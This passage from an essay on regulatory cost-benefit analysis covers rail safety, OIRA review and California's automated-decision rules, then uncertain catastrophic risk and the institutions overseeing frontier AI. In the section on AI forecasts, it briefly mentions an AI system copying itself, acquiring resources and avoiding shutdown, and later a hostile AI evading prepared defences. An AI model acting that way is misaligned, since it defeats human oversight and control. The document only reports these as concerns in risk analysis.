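| Discount rate | Cost over 20 years | Safety benefits over 20 years | Cost per dollar of benefit |
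|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $13.2 billion | $674 million | $20 |
| 7 percent | $9.5 billion | $440 million | $22 |

The main estimate left out possible business gains, such as running more trains on the same track, because experts disagreed about whether they would occur. Without such gains, the agency would have had to value safety about 20 times as highly as it did for the rule to break even.

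OIRA cleared the rule anyway, while Sunstein was in charge. The railroad agency had to issue it, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which chose after Fukushima to order vents that failed its cost-benefit test. Congress had specified the technology, the lines and the date in the statute, so the railroad agency could adjust only what Congress had left open. In 2012, after the railroads sued, the agency dropped two tests that would have forced them to install the system on some lines even after dangerous gases were no longer carried there.

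Most railroads were going to miss the 2015 deadline, and some warned that they would stop carrying passengers and chemicals when it passed. Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with extensions to 2020 for those that had made enough progress. In December 2020 the agency announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of track that required it. Freight railroads say they spent more than $10 billion, and commuter railroads reported about $4 billion. Upkeep will add to these sums, so the official cost forecast was about right or somewhat low.

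The delay in activating positive train control also led to deaths. In December 2017 a passenger train took a curve near DuPont, Washington, at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing three people. The system would have slowed the train, but it was not yet working on that line.

The system's benefits are harder to measure. The NTSB has listed 154 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented, which killed more than 300 people and injured about 6,800. Preventing about six deaths a year is worth $85 million at the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life (VSL). If the $14 billion system lasts 20 years, it costs $700 million a year. For the benefits to match that cost, preventing each injury would have to be worth about $4.5 million, nearly a third of the VSL, and many of the injuries were minor. A few years without a serious crash would not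 change this estimate, because there were many such years before the system existed.

The Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990 is a similar case, though no disaster prompted it. It forced airlines to replace noisy aircraft early. Steven Morrison, Clifford Winston and Tara Watson estimated that this cost about $10 billion and was worth about $5 billion to people living near airports. They also found that a different policy could have produced net benefits of $200 million. OIRA could not substitute that policy for the one Congress had chosen.

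### Letters that asked for rules

OIRA can also push an agency to act, as it did in the prompt letters that John Graham sent when he ran the office from 2001 to 2006. The letters had no legal force, and the agencies responded in different ways:

| What OIRA asked | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration: finish a rule to list trans fat on food labels | Issued the rule in 2003 |
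| Occupational Safety and Health Administration: consider requiring defibrillators in workplaces | Encouraged employers to buy them but did not require it |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration: consider a crash test in which only part of a car's front hits the barrier | Studied the test, then abandoned the rule in 2005 |

OIRA's trans fat letter had the clearest effect. The Food and Drug Administration had proposed the label in 1999 and then let it stall. When it issued the final rule, it expected the label to prevent between 250 and 500 deaths a year. Many manufacturers changed their recipes so that they could list zero trans fat on the label. Government scientists later found that trans fat levels in the blood of white American adults had fallen by 58 percent between 2000 and 2009. Bad publicity and local bans on trans fat in restaurants also contributed to the decline, and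 OIRA only sped up the labeling rule.

The highway agency may have been right to retreat, so its decision doesn't necessarily mean the prompt letter failed. The letter led to an investigation, in which tests suggested that makers of large vehicles would stiffen the front ends to pass. That would protect the legs of people inside but put people in smaller cars at greater risk. The investigation ended after a risk-risk analysis, which weighed those two effects against each other.

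Livermore calls the results useful but not overwhelming, and notes that an agency that works on OIRA's request may have to put off more valuable work. The letters do prove that cost-benefit review can do more than stop rules, but they depended on an administrator who wanted to send them, and no later president has made them a regular part of review.

### California's rules on automated decisions

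OIRA has no authority over state rules, but California has its own review process. A state agency that proposes a major regulation must estimate its effect on the economy and send the estimate to the state's Department of Finance. The department can criticize the analysis but cannot block the regulation.

The California Privacy Protection Agency went through this process with a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decisions. The rules on automated decisions covered software that companies use to help decide, for example, whom to hire, lend to or accept as a tenant. A company would have to tell people about the software, explain how it worked and, in many cases, let them opt out.

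In 2024 the agency estimated that the whole package would cost about 52,000 California businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, or about $67,000 each. Business groups circulated a critique by Capitol Matrix Consulting, which argued that the agency had left out some costs and exaggerated the benefits. Alastair Mactaggart, a member of the agency's board, thought the draft went too far, and Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in April 2025 about the burden on the state's technology industry.

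The board narrowed the rules in May. The draft had covered software that substantially helped a person make a decision, but the new version covered only software that replaced human judgment or came close to it. An employer could now avoid the rules by giving the final choice among applicants to a manager who knew how to interpret the software's ranking and had the authority to overrule it. The board also dropped the provisions on targeted advertising. The agency estimated that the changes cut the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules from $834 million to $143 million and exempted about 90 percent of the businesses the draft would have covered. The first-year cost of the whole package fell by about 64 percent, to roughly $1.2 billion. The board adopted the package in July, and the state's Office of Administrative Law, which checks that regulations are lawful and clear, approved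 it in September 2025. Companies have until January 2027 to comply with the automated-decision rules.

The agency used a standard method to estimate costs, based on the number of businesses, the hours of work each would need and the wages of the people doing it. Critics can see each of these figures and dispute it. The benefits estimate was much weaker. Nearly all the dollar benefits came from less cybercrime, which the agency expected to be worth $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036. That implies growth of about 52 percent a year for nine years. Reported cybercrime losses in California in 2023 were only about $2.2 billion, according to the FBI. Many victims never report their losses, but a 2036 saving 30 times as large as that total is very hard to believe.

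The cybercrime figure also had almost nothing to do with automated decisions. The agency described the benefits of fairer hiring and lending, and of knowing why a computer had rejected an application, but did not put a dollar value on them. When the board narrowed the rules, the analysis therefore included the $691 million saved but not the protection lost. The narrower rules may well be better, but the analysis can't be used to judge that, because it would have shown a gain however much protection the board removed.

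The agency could have asked how large the missing benefit would need to be for the rules to break even, and Californians could then have debated whether the protection was worth that much. The Justice Department asked this question about a rule that made toilet stalls easier to use in a wheelchair, an example the Cato Institute's reviewer takes from Sunstein's book. The rule cost $32.6 million a year more than the benefits the department could price. The department expected people with disabilities to use the stalls 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if they valued their safety and dignity at just under 5 cents a visit. The same calculation for California, with about 39 million residents, gives $21 a person for the original automated-decision rules in their first year and less than $4 for the final ones.

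It is also unclear how much the analysis mattered. Opponents could quote the cost figure, but the governor and the technology companies might have won the same changes without it. Haeder and Yackee faced the same difficulty with OIRA, where lobbyists and economists also work on a rule at the same time.

### Ten repeals for every new rule

President Trump's Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and limits the cost of regulation. For fiscal 2025, the total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, had to be significantly below zero.

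Since the limit counts only costs, the repeals can do more harm than the new rule does good. The hypothetical $300 million safety rule from earlier had net benefits of $126 million. To issue it, an agency would have to save at least $300 million by repealing other rules. Suppose it finds ten that cost exactly that much:

| Yearly benefits of the ten repealed rules | Net effect of the repeals | Net effect including the new rule |
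|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Gain of $200 million | Gain of $326 million |
| $600 million | Loss of $300 million | Loss of $174 million |

The order's limit treats these two cases the same. A careful agency would repeal the worst rules first, and decades of regulation have surely produced some bad ones. But an agency under pressure to reach ten repeals has a reason to pick rules that are expensive and easy to repeal, and the most expensive rules often have the largest benefits.

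Trump's first administration used a milder version, with two repeals for each new rule. Campau (2023), a former OIRA official, told a House committee that by the end of the administration's second fiscal year the government had saved $33 billion in regulatory costs, whereas the Obama administration had added $245 billion over the comparable period. These figures leave out what the public gained from the Obama rules or lost with the repeals. For fiscal 2025, the White House counted 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones and claimed savings of about $212 billion, again without reporting what the public gained or lost.

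Agencies still have to analyze the benefits they give up, but their estimates are becoming less complete. In January 2026 EPA issued limits on pollution from gas turbines without putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because it considered the figures too uncertain. EPA's rules accounted for nearly half of all the benefits in the fiscal 2023 totals, so if the agency generally stopped putting dollar values on them, the government's totals would show far lower benefits relative to costs.

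Shapiro (2020), in *OIRA's Dual Role and the Future of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, foresaw this conflict during Trump's first term. OIRA is supposed to insist on good analysis and also to monitor agencies for the president. Shapiro asked whether it could still insist on good analysis under a president who did not much care about cost-benefit analysis, and he considered moving the analysis out of OIRA.

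The courts may supply some of the balance. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, argue that judges increasingly expect an agency to show that a rule does more good than harm unless the statute forbids it to consider costs. They rely on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court faulted EPA for ignoring cost when it decided to regulate power plants. In most of their recent examples, judges struck down rules for costing too much, as a federal court in Texas did in 2026 with new paperwork for company mergers. But the principle also applies to repeals. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had dismissed their benefits without good reasons. An agency that counts only the savings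 from a repeal today risks having a court overturn it. The risk of court intervention is much lower when an agency never writes a worthwhile rule because it cannot find enough savings to offset the cost.

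## Choosing when the probability of disaster is unknown

A court can fault an agency for counting only costs, but it cannot supply a probability that nobody knows. This problem could decide the whole dispute over review, because probability neglect is an error only when the probability can be estimated. Sunstein conceded in 2002 that people may be reasonable to focus on the worst case when nobody can say how likely it is.

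Researchers use the term deep uncertainty for cases where nobody can assign a probability with reasonable confidence. Sunstein (2014) points out in *The Limits of Quantification* that this is a matter of degree, since even confident figures rest on estimates. An official who can't say whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000 still knows that it is below 1 in 2, and that may be enough to settle some cases.

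People dislike unknown probabilities. In a classic experiment, they can bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls or on an urn with an unknown mixture. Most prefer the first urn whichever color they have to bet on. That is inconsistent, because if fewer than half the balls in the second urn are red, more than half must be blue. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) argues that this caution often makes more sense outside the laboratory. If two models of a danger produce opposite results, experts may not understand the danger, and something may happen that neither model includes.

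### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis, which the Justice Department used for wheelchair-accessible toilets, can also show how large a reduction in risk would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and might prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion:

Required cut in yearly probability = $2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500

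The rule pays for itself if it prevents at least one such disaster every 500 years on average. Officials can calculate this without knowing how likely the disaster is, but they need some idea of the likelihood to use the answer, because a rule cannot remove more risk than there is:

| Yearly probability without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% |
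| 1 in 500 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200%, which is impossible |

Agencies have often used break-even analysis for rules against terrorism. Belcore and Ellig (2008), in *Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis*, counted 13 economically significant rules from the Department of Homeland Security's first five years, costing at least $4 billion a year in total, and judged most of the analyses seriously incomplete. One of the department's rules required travelers, including Americans, to show a passport or similar document to enter the country by land from Canada or Mexico. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation published a break-even analysis of this rule in 2008, using a commercial model built for insurers that put the average yearly loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion. The rule would have to reduce that loss by 7 to 13 percent to cover its cost, or by 14 to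 26 percent if the true risk were half as large.

A 7 percent reduction sounds modest, so a reader may accept it without asking whether checking documents at land borders would achieve it. The September 11 hijackers arrived by air with visas. Willis and LaTourrette were open about how much their answer depended on the estimated risk. But when an agency publishes only the break-even figure, officials have to guess how well the rule would work, and their guess then looks like part of the calculation.

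Sunstein suggests three ways to make the method more rigorous. An agency can look for upper and lower limits on the benefit, or compare it with benefits that already have a monetary value, such as a life saved. If neither is possible, the agency should say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be worth its cost.

In *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein imagines a rule that costs $400 million a year and is meant to make financial crises less likely. The agency knows roughly what a crisis would cost but not how much the rule would reduce the risk. If a crisis cost $4 trillion, the rule would have to cut the yearly probability by 1 in 10,000 to break even. Sunstein expects reviewers to press for better information but thinks a calculation like this may be the best anyone can do. However, the method can be abused in the same way as other claims about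 tiny reductions in risk, because nobody could disprove a cut of 1 in 10,000.

Break-even analysis works better when the missing number is a value instead of a probability. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, at a projected cost of $546 million to $620 million and with measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. The department could not price some of the benefits, such as sparing parents the lifelong anguish of backing over their own children. Most people can form a view about whether those unpriced benefits are worth the difference, but few have any basis for judging whether a border rule would stop one attack in ten.

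Farber (2014) warns in *Breaking Bad?* that officials may also misuse the break-even point. Suppose a $2 billion rule has a 90 percent chance of preventing $1 billion of harm and a 10 percent chance of preventing $50 billion. An official who asks whether the benefits will probably exceed the cost will reject the rule, even though its expected benefit is $5.9 billion. Farber doubts that agencies can reliably judge how bad things might get. He cites their failure to anticipate terrorists using airliners as weapons, a blowout at a deep-water oil well, and nuclear meltdowns caused by a tsunami. Officials who approve similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat the risk as zero.

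Passing a break-even test can also lead an agency to stop looking for a better rule. The Justice Department's standards against prison rape passed so easily that several commentators asked for stricter ones. The department declined, for reasons that Farber calls dubious. He also notes that Sunstein collected many examples of agencies using break-even analysis but no evidence that it improved their decisions.

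### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it requires no probabilities. In his article *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called it generally a terrible idea for regulation but identified several conditions under which it might be attractive. Under some of those conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also justify removing the danger. The important exception is a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. He developed that case in his book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), and Farber reports that Sunstein suggested safeguards so that officials would apply the rule sensibly.

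Suppose the worst case is a loss of $5 trillion, and the government can rule it out by paying $10 billion. Under maximin, the government should pay, and many people would agree. But under maximin it should also pay $4.9 trillion, even if the disaster is almost impossible, because a certain loss of $4.9 trillion is slightly better than the worst case. Sunstein therefore considers what the government would give up, including the chance of "miracles", his term for unlikely but enormous benefits from a new technology.

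Maximin also gives no guidance when every option has an equally bad worst case. If a government allows advanced AI, people might lose control of it. If the government forbids it, a hostile state or a careless company might build it first, or the world might lack a medicine that AI would have discovered in time for the next plague. If both worst cases are extinction, maximin ranks the options equally. An official could break the tie by asking which disaster is more likely, but maximin is meant for choices where the probabilities are unknown.

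### Weighing the best case against the worst

Farber prefers a method that also counts the best case. Decision theorists call it α-maxmin:

Value of an option = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The weight α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist, who follows maximin. Suppose a new technology might cost the country $500 billion or bring it $1 trillion, while a ban would bring neither:

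| α | Value of allowing the technology | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $625 billion | Allow |
| 0.5 | $250 billion | Allow |
| 0.9 | −$350 billion | Ban |

The choice changes when α reaches two-thirds. Farber likes the method because officials have to answer only three questions: what the best plausible outcome is, what the worst is, and how pessimistic to be. Politicians and voters can understand these questions, and elected or appointed officials have to take responsibility for the answers instead of leaving them to technical staff.

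But the method doesn't determine the right value of α, so two agencies with the same evidence can reach opposite decisions. The result also depends heavily on which extreme outcomes the agency considers. If opponents persuade it that the worst case is a loss of $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, a ban becomes the better choice for any α above one-sixth. Farber concedes that interest groups might exaggerate their scenarios. He would include only outcomes plausible enough to consider, but deciding which ones qualify takes at least a rough judgment of probability. Once a worst case qualifies, it gets the same weight whether its chance is 1 in 20 or 1 in 20 million, which could build probability neglect into the calculation.

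Another method, robust decision making, comes from RAND. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, redesign it to cope with them, and repeat. They want a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. However, they can test only futures that the model can represent. They also must not treat the share of runs in which a policy fails as its probability of failure. A policy that fails in 5 runs out of 1,000 does not necessarily have a 0.5 percent chance of failing. The method suits climate policy better than AI policy because scientists have detailed models of the climate.

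### What the White House tells agencies

Agencies get little official help in choosing among these methods. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, an agency that cannot estimate probabilities may describe several scenarios, add any information about which is most likely, and consider doing more research. Farber complained in 2022 that this advice did not explain how to build the scenarios or what to do with them.

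Farber's draft replacement appears in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*. It would require an agency to state plainly that it could not quantify how likely an outcome was, explain why the outcome mattered, and summarize the credible evidence. The agency would have to include unlikely catastrophes if scientific evidence supported them, but could leave out pure conjecture. It would also consult the White House budget office about methods such as α-maxmin. Farber adapted the test for catastrophes from the old regulation on environmental impact statements that the Supreme Court upheld in the mule deer case.

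The 2023 revision of the Circular gave agencies more room to count catastrophic losses, partly by letting them account for risk aversion. Suppose a family with $100,000 faces a 1 percent chance of losing $90,000. The average loss is $900, but if the family's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, it would pay almost $2,300 to remove the risk. An agency that counts only the average loss therefore undervalues protection against catastrophic losses.

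Agencies had hardly begun to use this guidance when the budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025. It had applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. It would have helped more with known risks than with deep uncertainty, since an analyst needs a probability to calculate how much extra a risk-averse family would pay. Agencies can still use scenarios and break-even analysis under the 2003 text. But an agency that wants to go further has a weaker case with OIRA, because officials treat the Circular as binding. Sunstein writes that an agency that proposed a 2 percent discount rate for benefits within the next 15 years would run into serious doubts, whatever its reasons, because the 2003 text did not allow it.

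### How far apart the estimates for AI are

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can justify a probability in three ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail here. Insurers use past frequencies to predict car accidents, but no past events are similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory for AI. The third way is personal judgment. Some forecasters have excellent records, but they earned them by predicting events such as elections, which happen often and have results that are known quickly. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.01 percent, a decade without the disaster will be very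 little evidence of who is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and rejected cost-benefit analysis based on such probabilities. They recommended policies that make society more resilient and would be useful under many views of how AI will develop. They also wanted governments to collect evidence that would reduce the uncertainty.

The published estimates support their complaint. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 and later a long debate among 22 people with opposing views. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023:

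| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Debaters worried about AI | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptical debaters | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

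Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of forecasting on ordinary questions. The two groups of debaters gave estimates that differ by a factor of about 170, but the institute chose them because they disagreed, so the gap exaggerates the spread among experts as a whole. Still, weeks of discussion barely changed their views. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best candidates was proof that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even that would have closed only a small part of the gap. All these figures are at least two years old, and AI has advanced so much since then that the same people might now answer differently.

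Unreliable estimates can still settle some questions. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and removes one-hundredth of the risk. With 330 million Americans and a value of a statistical life of $13 million, the measure is worth about $8.6 trillion before discounting on the worried debaters' estimate and about $51 billion on the skeptics', so its benefits exceed its cost on both. If the benefit came in 50 years, the measure would still pass on the skeptics' estimate at a discount rate of 3 percent, but not at 7 percent. A $1 trillion measure with the same effect would pass on the worried debaters' estimate and fail badly on the skeptics'.

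People who disagree greatly about the danger can therefore agree on cheap measures, if they also agree that the measures work. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against expensive ones. But a government that refuses to use any probability still has to decide how much to spend.

### Scenarios for insurers to price

People may not yet have thought of some of the AI disasters whose probability they need to know. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed stories of possible AI disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost.

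Carpenter and colleagues base the idea on the federal terrorism insurance program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta. The program specifies the street corner, the time and the wind, and insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway. After underwriters had estimated the losses, an agency would combine their figures with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publish the results and commission another scenario.

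Suppose a disaster would cost $500 billion and happen once in 1,000 years, an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst who has only a 20 percent chance of thinking of it will count $100 million on average and miss $400 million. Each new story about a possible disaster should reduce the amount missed. Carpenter and colleagues would keep the people who write the stories apart from the underwriters, so that the underwriters can give a frightening but far-fetched story a very low probability. They also warn against imposing the strictest regulation just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

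Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model shows why it helps to consider more disasters, but not that underwriters would price them correctly, because errors in the estimated losses average out to zero in its main version. They acknowledge that if underwriters consistently exaggerated a danger, the process could lead a regulator to ban something safe, and that nobody can check an estimate against reality unless the catastrophe occurs. The terrorism program is only a partial precedent, because insurers in the Atlanta example estimate the damage but not the probability, which is harder to estimate. Underwriters would also lose no money on a wrong estimate if they sold no insurance against that scenario.

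An underwriter needs a story's details to estimate the damage, but those details could also make the disaster seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often think a detailed story is more likely than a general event that includes it, even though it can't be. Carpenter and colleagues warn that writers may keep returning to disasters that come easily to mind. They also worry that terrorists could learn from published stories, and that a hostile AI system could avoid the actions people had prepared for.

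They report no trial, and say that trying the process is the best way to find out whether it is useful. A trial could give the same story to several groups of underwriters who do not confer. If their probabilities differed by a factor of 100, the process would have done little to reduce the disagreement. Researchers could also give some groups a short version of the story and others a longer version with extra conditions. The longer version describes a narrower event, so groups that gave it a higher probability would be making the error that Tversky and Kahneman found.

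The most useful test would involve smaller AI incidents, such as fraud, software failures and cyberattacks, which happen often enough to count. Writers would describe possible incidents for the coming year, underwriters would estimate their number and cost, and a second team would make forecasts from past data alone. Researchers would then compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. The process would have worked for small incidents if the writers anticipated more of the new kinds of incident than the second team did, and the underwriters' estimates were closer to the actual losses. It might still fail for catastrophes, but if it could not beat forecasts from past data on small incidents, a regulator would have little reason to trust its estimates of larger ones.

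## What each position implies for institutions judging AI risk

Some institution has to act on the estimates, whoever supplies them. In the United States, the Commerce Department, the White House, several states and the developers all judge the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). As of December 2026, Congress has not made any one of them responsible for all of that work.

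### Who judges frontier AI now

The Commerce Department tests models through a small office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more money and attention.

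The White House has a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not released the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027.

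Some states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though it does not let the state block a model.

Without an outside institution to judge AI risk, developers decide for themselves how cautious to be. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on that model's successors. Outsiders cannot tell whether six weeks is too long or too short.

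### The export controls of June 2026

The US government can already stop a model in some circumstances. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off access to two of its models because of export controls. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

Congress has exempted export controls from most of the procedures that apply to ordinary rules, and the Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring it to get a license. Officials can therefore restrict a model without publishing an estimate of the danger or the cost. Five days into the suspension, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that nobody had settled who should make such decisions, what evidence should justify them, or how the public would know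 the decisions were right.

Even a one-page analysis would help. Suppose suspending an AI model for three weeks would cost its users and the company $1 billion, and officials fear a cyberattack that would do $50 billion of damage. The suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that attack by at least 2 percentage points. Officials could then explain why they expect a reduction that large, for example because software companies need three weeks to repair flaws the model could exploit.

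A full OIRA review can take up to 90 days, which is too long for such a decision, since this suspension lasted less than three weeks. An emergency power could instead require officials to briefly state their reasons at the start and publish a full analysis within a few months. Outsiders could then tell whether officials ended a suspension because the company had fixed the problem, because the danger had been smaller than they thought, or because the cost was too high.

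### What delay costs

Defenders of cost-benefit review would require officials judging AI risk to state how likely the harm is, publish their analysis, and count the harm that delay causes, as risk-risk analysis does.

The most obvious harm from delay is the loss of benefits. If a new model's medical uses would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, delaying all of them by six weeks would lead to about 115 more deaths. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, that is a loss of $1.6 billion. The real loss could be much smaller, since doctors can keep using the previous model, and new drugs have to wait for clinical trials anyway.

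Delay can also push people toward other models. The day after Amodei's announcement, Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone can download, modify and run on their own hardware. If a suspended model has a 1 percent chance of enabling an attack and the model its users switch to has a 0.6 percent chance, the suspension lowers the risk by only 0.4 percentage points. The government cannot switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The risk of substitution is a weaker objection to suspension when the suspended model is far more capable than any substitute, which officials can test. OpenAI's leaders want shared safety standards partly so that cautious companies do not lose business to careless ones.

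A company that keeps training models while it cannot release them may later release one that is two steps ahead of its last, leaving society less time to adapt. OpenAI has long defended gradual releases for this reason. A company that delays training, as Anthropic says it will, does not build up a stock of unreleased models, though better chips and methods could still make its next model a larger jump.

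A fair analysis would also count the value of waiting for information. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to the public but has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Releasing it now would lose $10 billion on average. If a month's delay costs $200 million and allows a test that would reliably reveal the danger, waiting would gain $9.6 billion on average, because the company would still release the model in 98 cases out of 100 and would avoid the damage in the other two. A month's delay without a useful test would only add to the cost.

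### A technical agency or an industry regulator

People who trust specialists would give these estimates to a technical agency, and several bills in Congress would create or empower one:

| Bill | Who would decide | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Require testing before release and fine companies that avoid it |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
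| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | A new cabinet department | Approve advanced models before release |

The first bill, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to what Breyer wanted. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), the Energy Department would collect data on how likely AI incidents are, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and models on request. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

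Hawley and Blumenthal would not let the specialists decide which models to test, though. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and that only Congress could approve a new definition. This would stop officials from expanding their own power, but as training methods improve, models below that threshold could become dangerous and remain outside the program.

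Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes their plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary halt to some advanced models, and prison terms of up to 20 years. Sanders called AI "a national emergency" on the Senate floor on December 2. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The concern may be well founded, but OIRA does not review statutes, so Congress could pass the ban without estimating the risk it would remove or the benefits Americans would lose.

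Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them and punishes violations, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A similar body for AI could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff, and it would not depend on Congress for its budget. The president could not directly dismiss its board, although he probably could dismiss the commissioners who supervise it. In 2025, a California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, but the legislature did not pass it that year.

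FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while only six companies signed the White House accord. An AI regulator funded equally by those six would lose a sixth of its income if one withdrew. Nuclear plant operators are a closer match. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. The operators knew that another accident at any plant could lead the government to restrict all of them, and AI companies have a similar reason to watch one another. But many electric utilities had local monopolies and could share safety lessons with little to lose, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers.

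An industry body would probably need a government agency to approve its toughest decisions. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the decision. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, and these analogies support a public regulator because federal agencies regulate all three under binding rules.

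### A duty to look for dangers

Even a powerful agency may overlook a danger that nobody has brought to its attention. To address this, Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, in which OIRA would look across the whole government for worthwhile ways to reduce such risks before any agency had proposed a rule.

Livermore would have the president start the review with an executive order. OIRA would lead it with an interagency group, and the public would comment at least once. The group would work through the backlog of neglected risks and then update its findings regularly. It could recommend new rules, research funding, legislation or better methods of analysis. Livermore saw no lead agency for AI in 2022, so the group might recommend one early on.

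Defenders of cost-benefit review could support this plan, because Livermore wants OIRA to look for measures with large net benefits and rejects the precautionary principle as the standard. He also cites President Obama's order that agencies reexamine their existing rules, which led them to identify several hundred changes that promised billions of dollars in savings. However, companies knew which rules they disliked and had a reason to point them out. Few people would gain enough from preventing an unprecedented disaster to lobby for it.

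A president who opposed new regulation could also decline to start the review, or ignore its findings. Congress could reduce this problem with a statute that requires the review, sets a deadline, and makes agencies respond to each recommendation. OIRA, which Livermore already considers badly overstretched, would also need more staff.

Current efforts are less systematic. The White House says President Trump has asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks, but the report would not oblige any agency to respond. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. The caucus plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when AI systems malfunction. Such investigations would be useful after an incident but would not replace a regular search for risks beforehand.

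### Budgets based on the harm they prevent

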